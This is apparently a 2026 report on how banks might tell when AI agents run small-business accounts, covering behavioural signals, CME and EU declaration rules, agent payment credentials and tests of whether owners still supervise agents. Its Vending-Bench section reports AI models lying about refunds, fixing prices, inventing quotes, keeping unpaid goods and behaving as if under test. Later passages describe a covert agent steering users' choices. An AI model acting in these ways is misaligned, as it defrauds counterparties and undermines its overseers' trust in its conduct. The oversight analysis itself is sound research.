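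None of these businesses has been handed over entirely to an AI. Project Vend's shopkeeper had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to take part in every purchase. The KPMG company has a human supervisory board. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, but asks a human board for help when stuck, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. People also reviewed and carried out the dismissal, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. A bank that trained a model on these businesses would be training it on partly supervised agents.

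### Habits that changed during 2026

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. Its results show that a list of typical agent habits can quickly go out of date.

Several Claude models of early 2026 lied about refunds and formed price cartels. Opus 4.8 had dropped most of this behavior by May, although it still fixed prices in some runs, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. The deception returned in June with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

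By September, three newer models had stopped colluding but still deceived suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 placed orders too small for wholesale prices and haggled weakly, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model also suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of a test. Because of this suspicion, which was partly right, it might behave differently in a real shop.

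| Habit | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Large discounts | Common in Project Vend's first phase | Down about 80% in the second |
| Generous refunds | Tripled under Project Vend's AI chief executive | Opus 5 ignored valid complaints in an August 2026 simulation |
| Odd stock | Tungsten cubes in an office shop in 2025 | Eggs and too many candles in 2026 |
| Price-fixing | Common in some Claude models of early 2026 | Absent from the three models tested in September |
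| Deceiving suppliers | Rare in Opus 4.8 | Back in Fable 5 and the September models |

A fixed rule based on refunds can miss some agents. A bank that learned from Project Vend to treat rising refunds as a sign of an agent would have missed the Opus 5 agent described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The difference in refunds may not be due to the models alone. Project Vend's agent served real colleagues who pestered it for favours, while Opus 5 ran in a simulation with instructions to make more money than its rivals.

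Humans have some of these habits too. Human buyers have long bluffed about having a cheaper quote elsewhere, and if the bluff works, the bank sees only a slightly smaller payment.

Poor results are weak evidence that an agent runs a business, even if they last longer than other signs, because new human businesses often lose money too. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of about $15,500 on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, but agents do much worse with real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which asks AI models to invent and run real online businesses, listed early ventures such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. The kitchenware shop's agent would have an easier task than these ventures because it would take over existing customers and suppliers.

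Losses may in turn change an agent's attitude to risk. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent picks, and that some of the options available for recovering were harmful. A bank that saw the shop take sudden risks after a bad quarter would have good reason to investigate, but a desperate human owner might take the same risks.

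### When many accounts change together

If an agent's habits change with its model, a model update might help reveal which shops let agents make their decisions. If thousands of shops used agents built on the same model, an update could shift their refunds, order sizes or choice of suppliers in the same week. Owners who made their own decisions would have no reason to change then. This is an inference from the experiments above, and no bank appears to have tested it.

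Suppose a bank serves 10,000 small shops, 1,000 of which are run by the same AI model. Refunds average 5% of sales, and each shop's monthly figure has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. An update to the model then raises refunds by half a percentage point. That change would be too small to distinguish from normal variation at a single shop, but the average across the 1,000 shops would rise by about eight standard errors, which would be easy to detect.

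The bank doesn't know which 1,000 shops to look at, though. Across all 10,000, the average rises by only 0.05 points, or 2.5 standard errors. That calculation assumes that the other causes of refunds are unrelated from shop to shop, but a postal strike would raise refunds everywhere.

Identifying individual shops is even harder. If the bank compared one shop's refunds in the month before each update with those in the month after, it would need almost 300 updates to detect the half-point effect at three standard errors. Combining refunds with many other habits would reduce that number, but probably not to the few updates a model receives in a year.

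Frequent releases also make the comparison less clear. Andon Labs tested five new Claude models between late May and mid-November 2026, and customers do not all switch on the same day. Like the outage test for payment timing, this signal would be better for estimating how much a bank's customers rely on AI than for finding a particular shop. An update could also change the choices of owners who ask a chatbot for advice and then decide for themselves.

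### What emails and messages show

The bank would have little of the shop's writing to examine, although writing seems a more direct clue because many people think they can recognise AI prose. The bank sees only the messages sent to it and the short references attached to payments, not the shop's emails to suppliers or customers.

Early detectors of AI text were poor with short passages. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written texts in its own evaluation and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and withdrew it that July. Detectors have improved since. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial product they tested made very few errors, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. However, that result predates the models of 2026. A typical message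 to a bank, such as "Please raise my daily limit to $5,000", is also only a few words long and could come from anybody.

Agents can also write in whatever style their users request. One participant in Project Deal asked their agent to write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout the negotiations. Another agent falsely said it had just moved into a new place. A chatty reply with personal details is therefore weak evidence that the owner wrote it.

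As with typing, even a perfect detector of AI-written text would reveal little about who controls a shop, because owners also use AI to draft messages. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 shop owners polish their emails with a chatbot but make every decision themselves, while another 60 have handed their shops to agents that write every email. The detector would flag all 660 shops, but agents would run only 9% of them. It would also miss an agent that ran the shop while the owner typed the occasional message to the bank.

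A change in the content of an owner's messages may be more useful than a change in style. An owner who used to ask about fee increases, but now answers every query within seconds and asks no questions, may have stopped paying attention. The bank would need years of correspondence to notice this, and many customers never write to their bank.

### Other reasons a shop changes its ways

Owners change how they run a business for many reasons unrelated to AI. The table lists some that could look like a handover at the kitchenware shop, along with evidence that might help the bank tell them apart.

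| Cause | What might change | What might identify it |
|---|---|---|
| New manager | Suppliers, refunds and tone, all at once | A new salary payment |
| Owner's illness | Late orders and fewer new products | A return to old habits on recovery |
| Growth | Larger orders and new suppliers | Sales rise first |
| New stock software | More regular order sizes | Other choices stay the same |
| Handover to an agent | Any of these, or nothing | Possibly a new payment to an AI company |

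Each clue can mislead. A family member may manage the shop without a salary, and an agent can make the business grow. A subscription to an AI service shows only that the owner pays for AI, perhaps just to use a chatbot for emails.

Causes can also combine. Suppose the agent has proposed every order since month seven and the owner has checked each one carefully, changing only a few. The shop's choices would already reflect the agent's style, so the bank might raise an alert while the owner was still in control. If the owner then fell ill in month ten and let the agent carry on alone, the real handover would happen that month, but the orders would look almost the same as in month nine.

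## Rules and technical standards for declaring automated activity

The methods so far try to infer what the kitchenware shop's owner already knows, which is that an agent started making the payments in month seven. A rule could require the owner to tell the bank when this happens. CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, has had a similar rule since June 2011, requiring every electronic order to be marked as entered by a person or a machine.

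### From finding every agent to finding the undeclared ones

Suppose a bank has 1,000 small shops as customers, and agents operate 200 of the accounts. The bank's detector catches 90% of the agent-operated accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 800. Without a duty to declare automated activity, the bank gets 220 alerts, of which 180 are correct and 40 (18%) are false.

If the bank requires owners to declare their agents and 180 of the 200 do, only 20 undeclared agents remain. The same detector catches 18 of them and still wrongly flags 40 shops. The bank has 58 alerts to review instead of 220, but the share of false alarms rises to 69%. The real share could be higher, because owners who hide an agent from the bank may also disguise how it types.

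A duty to declare agents would also let the bank act on an alert without showing any crime or harm, because an undeclared agent would break the rules even if the payments were lawful. At present, software on an account usually gives the bank only a reason to ask a question. The 180 declared accounts would also give the bank labelled examples of agents at work, which it lacks today. They would be labelled examples of handovers only if the declaration also asked who supervised the agent and the owners answered accurately.

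### How CME marks its orders

An order reaches Globex, CME's electronic trading platform, as a message whose required fields include the price, the quantity, the account number, an operator ID for the person or team responsible, and the "manual order indicator". CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019) permits two values for the indicator, Y for manual and N for automated.

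CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual if an individual enters it directly into the trading software, "typically via keyboard, mouse or touch screen", and the software sends the whole order to be matched at once. An order is automated if a system generates or routes it without human intervention.

People who place both manual and automated orders have to mark each order separately. If a trader enters one order by hand and software then places related orders automatically, the first is manual and the others are automated. CME's mark records who operates the account rather than who controls it. If a trader types in an order for 500 contracts but an algorithm decides when to send them to the market, the order is automated, even though the trader chose what to buy and how much. A trader who copies every order from a computer model's recommendations,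 without thinking about any of them, enters manual orders.

The rules for operator IDs may be more useful to a bank. Each person must use their own ID and may not share it. A team that runs an automated trading system may share a team ID, but only for automated orders. If a team member enters an order by hand, it must carry that person's own ID, which leaves a dated record of the intervention.

A bank could copy this by giving the shop's owner and the agent separate logins. It would see the owner's payments stop in month seven and the agent's begin. It still wouldn't see an owner carefully checking each payment in the agent's window, but it would no longer have to guess from keystrokes who was making the payments.

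CME requires clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, to tell customers about the marking requirement and verify with them that they are filling in the field correctly. A clearing firm must also act if it knows, or ought to know, that a customer is filling it in incorrectly. Firms keep the order records for at least five years.

The penalties for a wrong mark are modest. CME Group's *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Certification* (2020) sets summary fines for reporting errors at $1,000 to $5,000 per offence for individuals and up to $10,000 for firms. CME may send a warning letter for a first offence, but no more than one in 12 months for the same offence. It can bring formal charges in serious cases.

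### The cases CME has punished

No published CME case appears to have been based on an order wrongly marked as manual or automated. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Fine* (2022) records a $1,000 fine, the minimum, against Futures International for errors in account numbers and its use of temporary accounts for grouped orders. The notice could easily be mistaken for a case about marking because it quotes the rule that lists the manual order indicator among the required fields.

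Cases about operator IDs have led to much larger fines. FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules* describes charges that Andrew Middlebrooks let an employee enter orders under Middlebrooks's ID for about eleven weeks in 2021 and failed to supervise the employee properly. National Law Review reports that another trader used colleagues' IDs in 2015 to enter large orders without intending to trade. That trader, who also refused to answer some of CME's questions, was fined $100,000 and suspended for three months. Both cases involved one person using another's ID, along with other misconduct, so they don't show how much CME would fine someone for passing off software as a human.

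The lack of cases could mean that the marks are accurate, since a trader gains little from a false one. It could also mean that CME rarely checks them or handles errors with warning letters. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counts 846 notices from 2018 to 2024, with a median fine of $40,000. The most common subjects were spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them), failure to supervise employees, and wash trading, in which traders in effect buy from themselves and so avoid real market risk.

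In an older review, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, found CME's enforcement inadequate. It told CME and its sister exchange CBOT to check at least once a year how they assigned IDs to automated systems, and to set a minimum fine for record-keeping failures that would be "sufficient to deter recidivist behavior".

Banks would find such a rule harder to administer. A futures order must include the mark to comply with the message format, and a clearing firm guarantees the customer's trades with its own money. A small business owner has no equivalent guarantor and may not know whether a product counts as an agent, an accounting program or both.

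### Europe's record of who made the decision

Since January 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that report a trade to their regulator to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. A separate field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade. Each algorithm has its own code. If several people or algorithms take part, the firm decides which one was primarily responsible using criteria it set in advance.

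The table compares the two systems in simplified form.

| What happens | CME mark | EU decision field | EU execution field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader decides and enters the order | Manual | Trader | Trader |
| Trader decides, algorithm places the order | Automated | Trader | Algorithm |
| Algorithm decides, trader enters the order unchanged | Manual | Algorithm | Trader |
| Algorithm decides and places the order | Automated | Algorithm | Algorithm |

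The third row is the case of the shop owner who types in whatever the agent recommends. Neither CME's mark nor typing analysis would reveal the agent, but the EU record would identify the algorithm if the firm reported truthfully.

The EU fields cover only decisions made inside the investment firm, so they don't show how a client reached a decision before placing an order. They also don't show whether anyone was watching the algorithm. Separate EU rules require the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor its activity in real time, and the firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. A bank that only asked customers to declare their agents would be adopting the EU's record-keeping without its supervision requirements.

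### One agent payment, step by step

The agent in the kitchenware shop uses the owner's browser and login, so it declares nothing. Suppose instead that it runs on its provider's servers and uses the systems that technology companies and card networks launched in 2025. It needs to buy 20 pans at $20 each from a wholesaler's website.

These systems rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

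Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, records an owner's permission in signed "mandates". For example, an owner could sign an intent mandate that lets an agent buy kitchenware from approved wholesalers for up to $500 an order until a set date. The owner's phone or computer holds the private key for signing, which the owner might unlock with a fingerprint.

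Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, let AI agents pay with tokens instead of card numbers. The card network links each token to a particular agent, so a thief could not simply use a stolen token elsewhere. The card's issuer can check that the owner has agreed.

**The agent visits the wholesaler.** Under a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each web request. The request carries the signature, its expiry time and a pointer to the provider's public key. The signature covers the wholesaler's domain name, so another site can't reuse it. The wholesaler checks the signature and learns which provider sent the request, but not who the customer is or what the customer wants.

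Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. It lets the wholesaler check whether Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent is there to browse or to pay.

The wholesaler signs a statement that it will supply 20 pans for $400. If the owner is present, they sign a cart mandate for exactly those goods at that price. If not, the agent makes the purchase under the intent mandate, because $400 is within the limit.

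**The bank receives the payment.** The agent submits the token, and a payment mandate can show the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the owner was present. This is the closest equivalent to CME's mark, but it is more informative because "present" means that the owner approved a specific purchase, not that the owner typed it in.

| Credential | Who issues it | What it proves | How it ends |
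|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The agent's provider | The request came from that provider | It expires, or the provider withdraws its key |
| Visa agent signature | The provider, using a key that Visa recognises | Visa has approved the agent | It expires, or Visa stops recognising the key |
| Card token | The card network | This agent may use this card | The network or the card issuer cancels it |
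| Intent mandate | The owner | The owner agreed to these limits | It reaches its expiry date |
| Cart mandate | The wholesaler and the owner | Both agreed to these goods at this price | It covers one purchase |

If the owner changed their mind before the intent mandate expired, the quickest remedy would probably be to cancel the token. The mandate would still exist, but the agent would have no card to use.

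### How widely agents use these credentials

Most of the evidence on use in late 2026 concerns launches and plans rather than payments. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Cloudflare can check such signatures. Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its US cardholders by the end of 2025, but that plan shows only how many people could use it.

The systems also do not yet work together. Gordon reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced only on 6 September 2026 that they had begun work on a common framework for recognising trusted agents, through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. In October, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quoted Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, describing a future in which an agent could point to a verified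 individual who had authorised it to act within certain limits.

That future also depends on reliable digital identities for people, which many countries lack. Sweden and Norway have digital bank IDs, and Singapore has a national login. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. In the United States, only some states offer digital driving licences, and Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with them.

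Agents that run on the customer's own computer are harder to identify through signed requests. A provider cannot safely put its private key on thousands of laptops, because anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the provider's agents. The kitchenware shop's original agent runs locally, so a bank that relied on signed requests would not detect it.

### What a valid mandate leaves out

Suppose the owner signs a one-year intent mandate in month seven and never looks at the shop again. In month fifteen, the agent orders another 20 pans. The provider's signature is valid, Visa still approves the agent, the token works and the price is below $500. The bank can prove that the verified owner authorised such purchases eight months earlier. All of these checks would pass even if the owner had been unable to supervise the agent during those eight months.

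A valid mandate shows that a person once gave the agent authority, but not that anyone still supervises how the agent uses it. Similarly, an owner's signed letter allowing a manager to buy stock is good evidence of the manager's authority, but it doesn't show that the owner has read the accounts since.

Shorter mandates would help a little. If the owner had to renew them every month, they would soon lapse once the owner died or forgot the shop. But someone can sign in seconds without reading anything, so establishing whether an approval is meaningful requires testing the person.

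The dates of the signatures may be more useful than their validity. If the owner last signed a cart mandate in month six and every later payment was marked "not present", the bank would know that the owner had not approved a specific purchase through the system since then. This would not prove a handover, because the owner might still review payments afterwards, but it would give the bank a better reason to ask about one than a payment at three in the morning does.

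An agent can also change while its mandate stays the same. Ten months in, the provider might replace the underlying AI model with one that negotiates harder or refunds less. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change the agent's instructions or broaden its mandate, with a response proportionate to the risk of the change. Payment schemes could similarly end a mandate after a major change, so that the owner would have to decide whether to grant it again.

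### For and against know-your-agent rules

Know-your-agent proposals would make this kind of identification a normal condition of access to accounts. The strongest practical reason for them is that banks now struggle to tell a customer's agent from a thief's. Daly reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents, partly because it is hard to know which activity a customer has authorised. Shikiar thinks they are right to do so while agents lack verifiable credentials. If agents had credentials, a bank could let one pay invoices of up to $500 and refuse another.

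Identification would also help after something went wrong. An International Monetary Fund note from April 2026, which Gordon cites, points out that an AI agent can respond differently to the same instruction, while payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability. A signed record would at least show which agent acted and what its user had allowed.

A weakness of a voluntary scheme is that owners can ignore it. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers who give an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms of service. An owner who has done this already has a working agent and little reason to register it.

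CME accepts automated orders, so traders lose nothing by declaring them. But if a bank blocks the agents that are declared to it, honest owners have a reason not to declare theirs, and the undeclared group will include many ordinary shops. A declaration rule would probably work only if banks gave declared agents some form of access.

Registration would also cost money. A large provider could afford to have several card networks and banks vet its agent, but a small developer might not be able to, and an open-source program may have no company behind it to apply. The networks and banks would decide which agents to approve, and banks have a commercial interest in that decision.

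Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, explains that banks have a financial interest in restricting agents, which could move customers' idle money out of accounts that pay almost nothing. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. The security concerns may be genuine, but a bank that wanted to protect those deposits would have reason to set the same restrictions.

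For customers, liability is the most serious objection. A signed mandate is evidence that the customer authorised a payment, so a bank could use it to refuse a refund when the agent bought the wrong thing. US rules already limit consumers' protection when they give someone else the means to use their account, and it isn't clear how those rules apply when they give it to software. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law in court. The kitchenware shop would be in a weaker position, because the US rules protect consumers and not business accounts.

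### What bank regulators had said by December 2026

US bank regulators have said much more about the AI that banks use than about the agents their customers use. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised their guidance on managing model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC's explanation that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

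On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its bank examiners that addresses agents. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence" in the document. The framework covers banks' own use of AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that such guidance is not legally binding but banks usually follow it closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

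In the framework, the OCC suggests that banks can classify risk by the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Its example is a simple program with permission to start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach would suit customers' agents well. A bank applying it to the shop would consider what the agent could do with the account and who was checking, more than which model the agent used.

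Regulators have mostly commented on customers' agents in private. Albu reports that bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in the use of these agents and that the Fed declined to comment. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable for mistakes.

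State attorneys general have called on Congress to take a more active approach than the federal agencies, which decided to leave agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that regulators had begun examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, including whether those policies were unfair. No US bank regulator appears to have required customers to declare an agent, or banks to ask about one. If the kitchenware shop's bank wanted to know whether the shop used an agent, it would have to write its own question and decide what to do if the owner said yes.

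## Testing whether the human can still take charge

If the kitchenware shop's bank asked whether an agent ran the account, it would have only the owner's word. To test whether the owner can still take charge, the bank could repeat the identity check, phone the owner without warning to ask about recent decisions, hold a drill in which the owner has to stop the agent, or inspect the records of what the owner approved. No bank appears to have published a trial of these checks for this purpose. The closest evidence comes from programmers who use AI agents, doctors who get advice from software, and airport staff who screen bags.

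### A face check and an unannounced call

In a repeat identity check, the owner takes a live photo and the bank compares it with the passport from the original application. A match shows that the verified person is alive, reachable and willing to cooperate. Someone who had quietly bought the shop and kept using the old owner's login would fail. An owner who ignored the shop would still pass, as with the delivery apps' daily face checks.

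PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* calls for a more ambitious check, continuous validation that a person "remains in control of the delegation". The article lists informed consent, clear limits on the agent and transactions that fit expected patterns. Like a payment mandate, all three could still be in place after the owner had stopped monitoring the agent. The article relies heavily on Trulioo, which sells identity checks.

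The bank can test the owner's understanding of the shop with an unannounced call. It might ask why the shop changed its pan supplier last month, what the old supplier charged and what else the owner considered. Good answers show that the owner knows what the shop is doing, but not whether the owner made those decisions or just read the agent's summary of them.

A fluent explanation is also weak evidence of independent judgment. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their expertise.

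Failing the call is also ambiguous, because an owner who is in control may not remember the details of 300 payments a month, or may sensibly distrust a stranger who phones claiming to be from the bank. The bank could invite the owner to ring back on a trusted number, but that would give the owner time to consult the agent.

### A stop drill

In a stop drill, the owner agrees in advance that the bank will send a request at some point in the next three months. When it arrives, the owner has to halt the agent's payments, cancel a $1 test payment, place one order without the agent's help and then restart the agent. The bank can time each step and check whether the payments stop.

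Passing the drill proves that the owner has the right passwords, can find the controls and can run at least a small part of the business by hand. The drill might also uncover something the owner didn't know, such as a script written by the agent that kept paying suppliers after the agent was off. The main drawback is the interruption, which could lose sales in December.

The drill doesn't test whether the owner would notice a reason to stop the agent, because the bank supplies the reason. Even people who notice can be slow to act. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. The shop's owner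 has no such monitoring system.

### Reading the approval records

If the agent needs the owner's approval before it pays, its software can record what it proposed, when the owner opened the proposal, how long they spent on it and what they changed. These records would expose an owner who approved 70 payments in a minute. Records that suggest careful review prove only that someone using the owner's login opened the proposals and responded, which could have been the agent if it uses the same login.

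The share of proposals that an owner approves is a misleading measure of control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may be right, but a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe an automatic reviewer that approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. Yet in a separate test, the same reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

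Frequent refusals don't prove judgment either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that a treatment meant to make participants care about how they looked to others reduced how often they followed an AI's recommendations by 4.5 percentage points. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but when they overrode it, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Their overall score fell by 2.7 points. An owner who knew the bank counted refusals might likewise turn down a few good payments for show.

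### How often programmers let agents run

Programmers have used agents heavily for longer than shop owners have, and the companies that sell the agents have published some figures. Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the figure on new users, and the last figure comes from Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool.

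| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that Claude Code users approve | 97% |
| Plans that Claude Code users reject | 39% |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% |
| Claude Code users who have ever switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |
| New users' Claude Code sessions that run with full automatic approval | About 20% |
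| Chats in Cursor's automatic-review mode that interrupt the user at least once | About 7% |

The first two rows suggest that people check what an agent intends to do, then approve the individual steps with little scrutiny. The shop's owner might do the same, arguing over the monthly buying plan and then approving every payment under it. A bank that inspected only the payment approvals would underestimate how much control the owner has.

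People who switch off approval may still be watching. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports from Anthropic's data that experienced users use automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They have moved from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

The most direct test of approval is an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

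Those rates probably overstate how careless people are with their own property. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and some of the decline may be because faster clickers reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss because the command was obvious and the testers were professionals.

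### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An agent that ran the shop well for three months would build trust in much the same way.

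People also reject less when rejecting takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to correct errors accepted more of them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The shop's owner will probably reject fewer suppliers if each rejection means having to find a replacement.

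Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agents, so the agents could have changed far fewer than 86% of the choices.

Not every study finds the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against simple copying. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026)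 compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A shop owner has money at stake and knows the trade, which should help, but an owner who has been away from the business for months will find most answers harder to check. A bank therefore can't use the research to determine whether a particular owner's approval is real. It would have to test that owner with errors it already knows about.

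### Planting errors

Airports test their screeners every day with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the live image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again without it. Otherwise, the system records a miss. US clinical laboratories face a similar test when they process samples whose results the examiners already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose such "seeded" tests for AI companies. The tests would mix flawed proposals in with an agent's real ones and count how many the humans overrule.

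The shop's bank could plant three errors among the 70 or so payments that the owner approves in a week. One might be a duplicate invoice, another a regular supplier's invoice with a new account number, and the third an order for 2,000 pans instead of 20. The owner would have agreed to such tests in advance, and the bank would block the three payments even if the owner approved them.

Suppose the pass mark is two out of three. If the owner catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the chance of catching exactly two plus the chance of catching all three:

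P(pass) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For an attentive owner with p = 0.8, this is 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896.

| Chance of catching each error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (attentive owner) | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.136 (average of Anthropic's testers) | 5.0% |
| 0.05 (owner who barely looks) | 0.7% |

The test separates the first owner from the last very well, though it fails about one attentive owner in ten. Retesting those who fail would cut that to about 1%, while the owner who barely looks would have only a 1.4% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. In practice the errors aren't fully independent, since an attentive owner with flu might miss all three, so the retest should come a few weeks later.

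Three errors are very few by airport standards. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They needed about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, and an average of 214 to reach 0.8, the level recommended when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they used, three images would give a reliability of only about 0.07.

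The bank has an easier task, because an attentive owner differs from an absent one much more than trained screeners differ from one another. If half the owners caught 80% of errors and the other half caught 5%, a test with three errors would have a reliability of about 0.8. A short test can therefore find owners who have stopped looking, but it can't fairly rank the others by how careful they are.

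Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on real items, so the scores are useful. But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. The shop's owner might similarly spot a crude fake invoice planted as a test but miss a subtle one that is actually fraudulent.

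Planting errors may also change the behavior being tested. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports plant threat images partly to keep screeners alert. An owner who expects three planted errors a month may start reading invoices again. That would be good for the bank, but it would then learn little from the score about how the owner behaved before the tests began.

### What if the owner asks the agent?

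The main objection to all these tests of knowledge is that an owner can ask the agent for the answers. The test then measures how well the owner and agent perform together, so an owner who knows nothing can pass with a strong agent's help.

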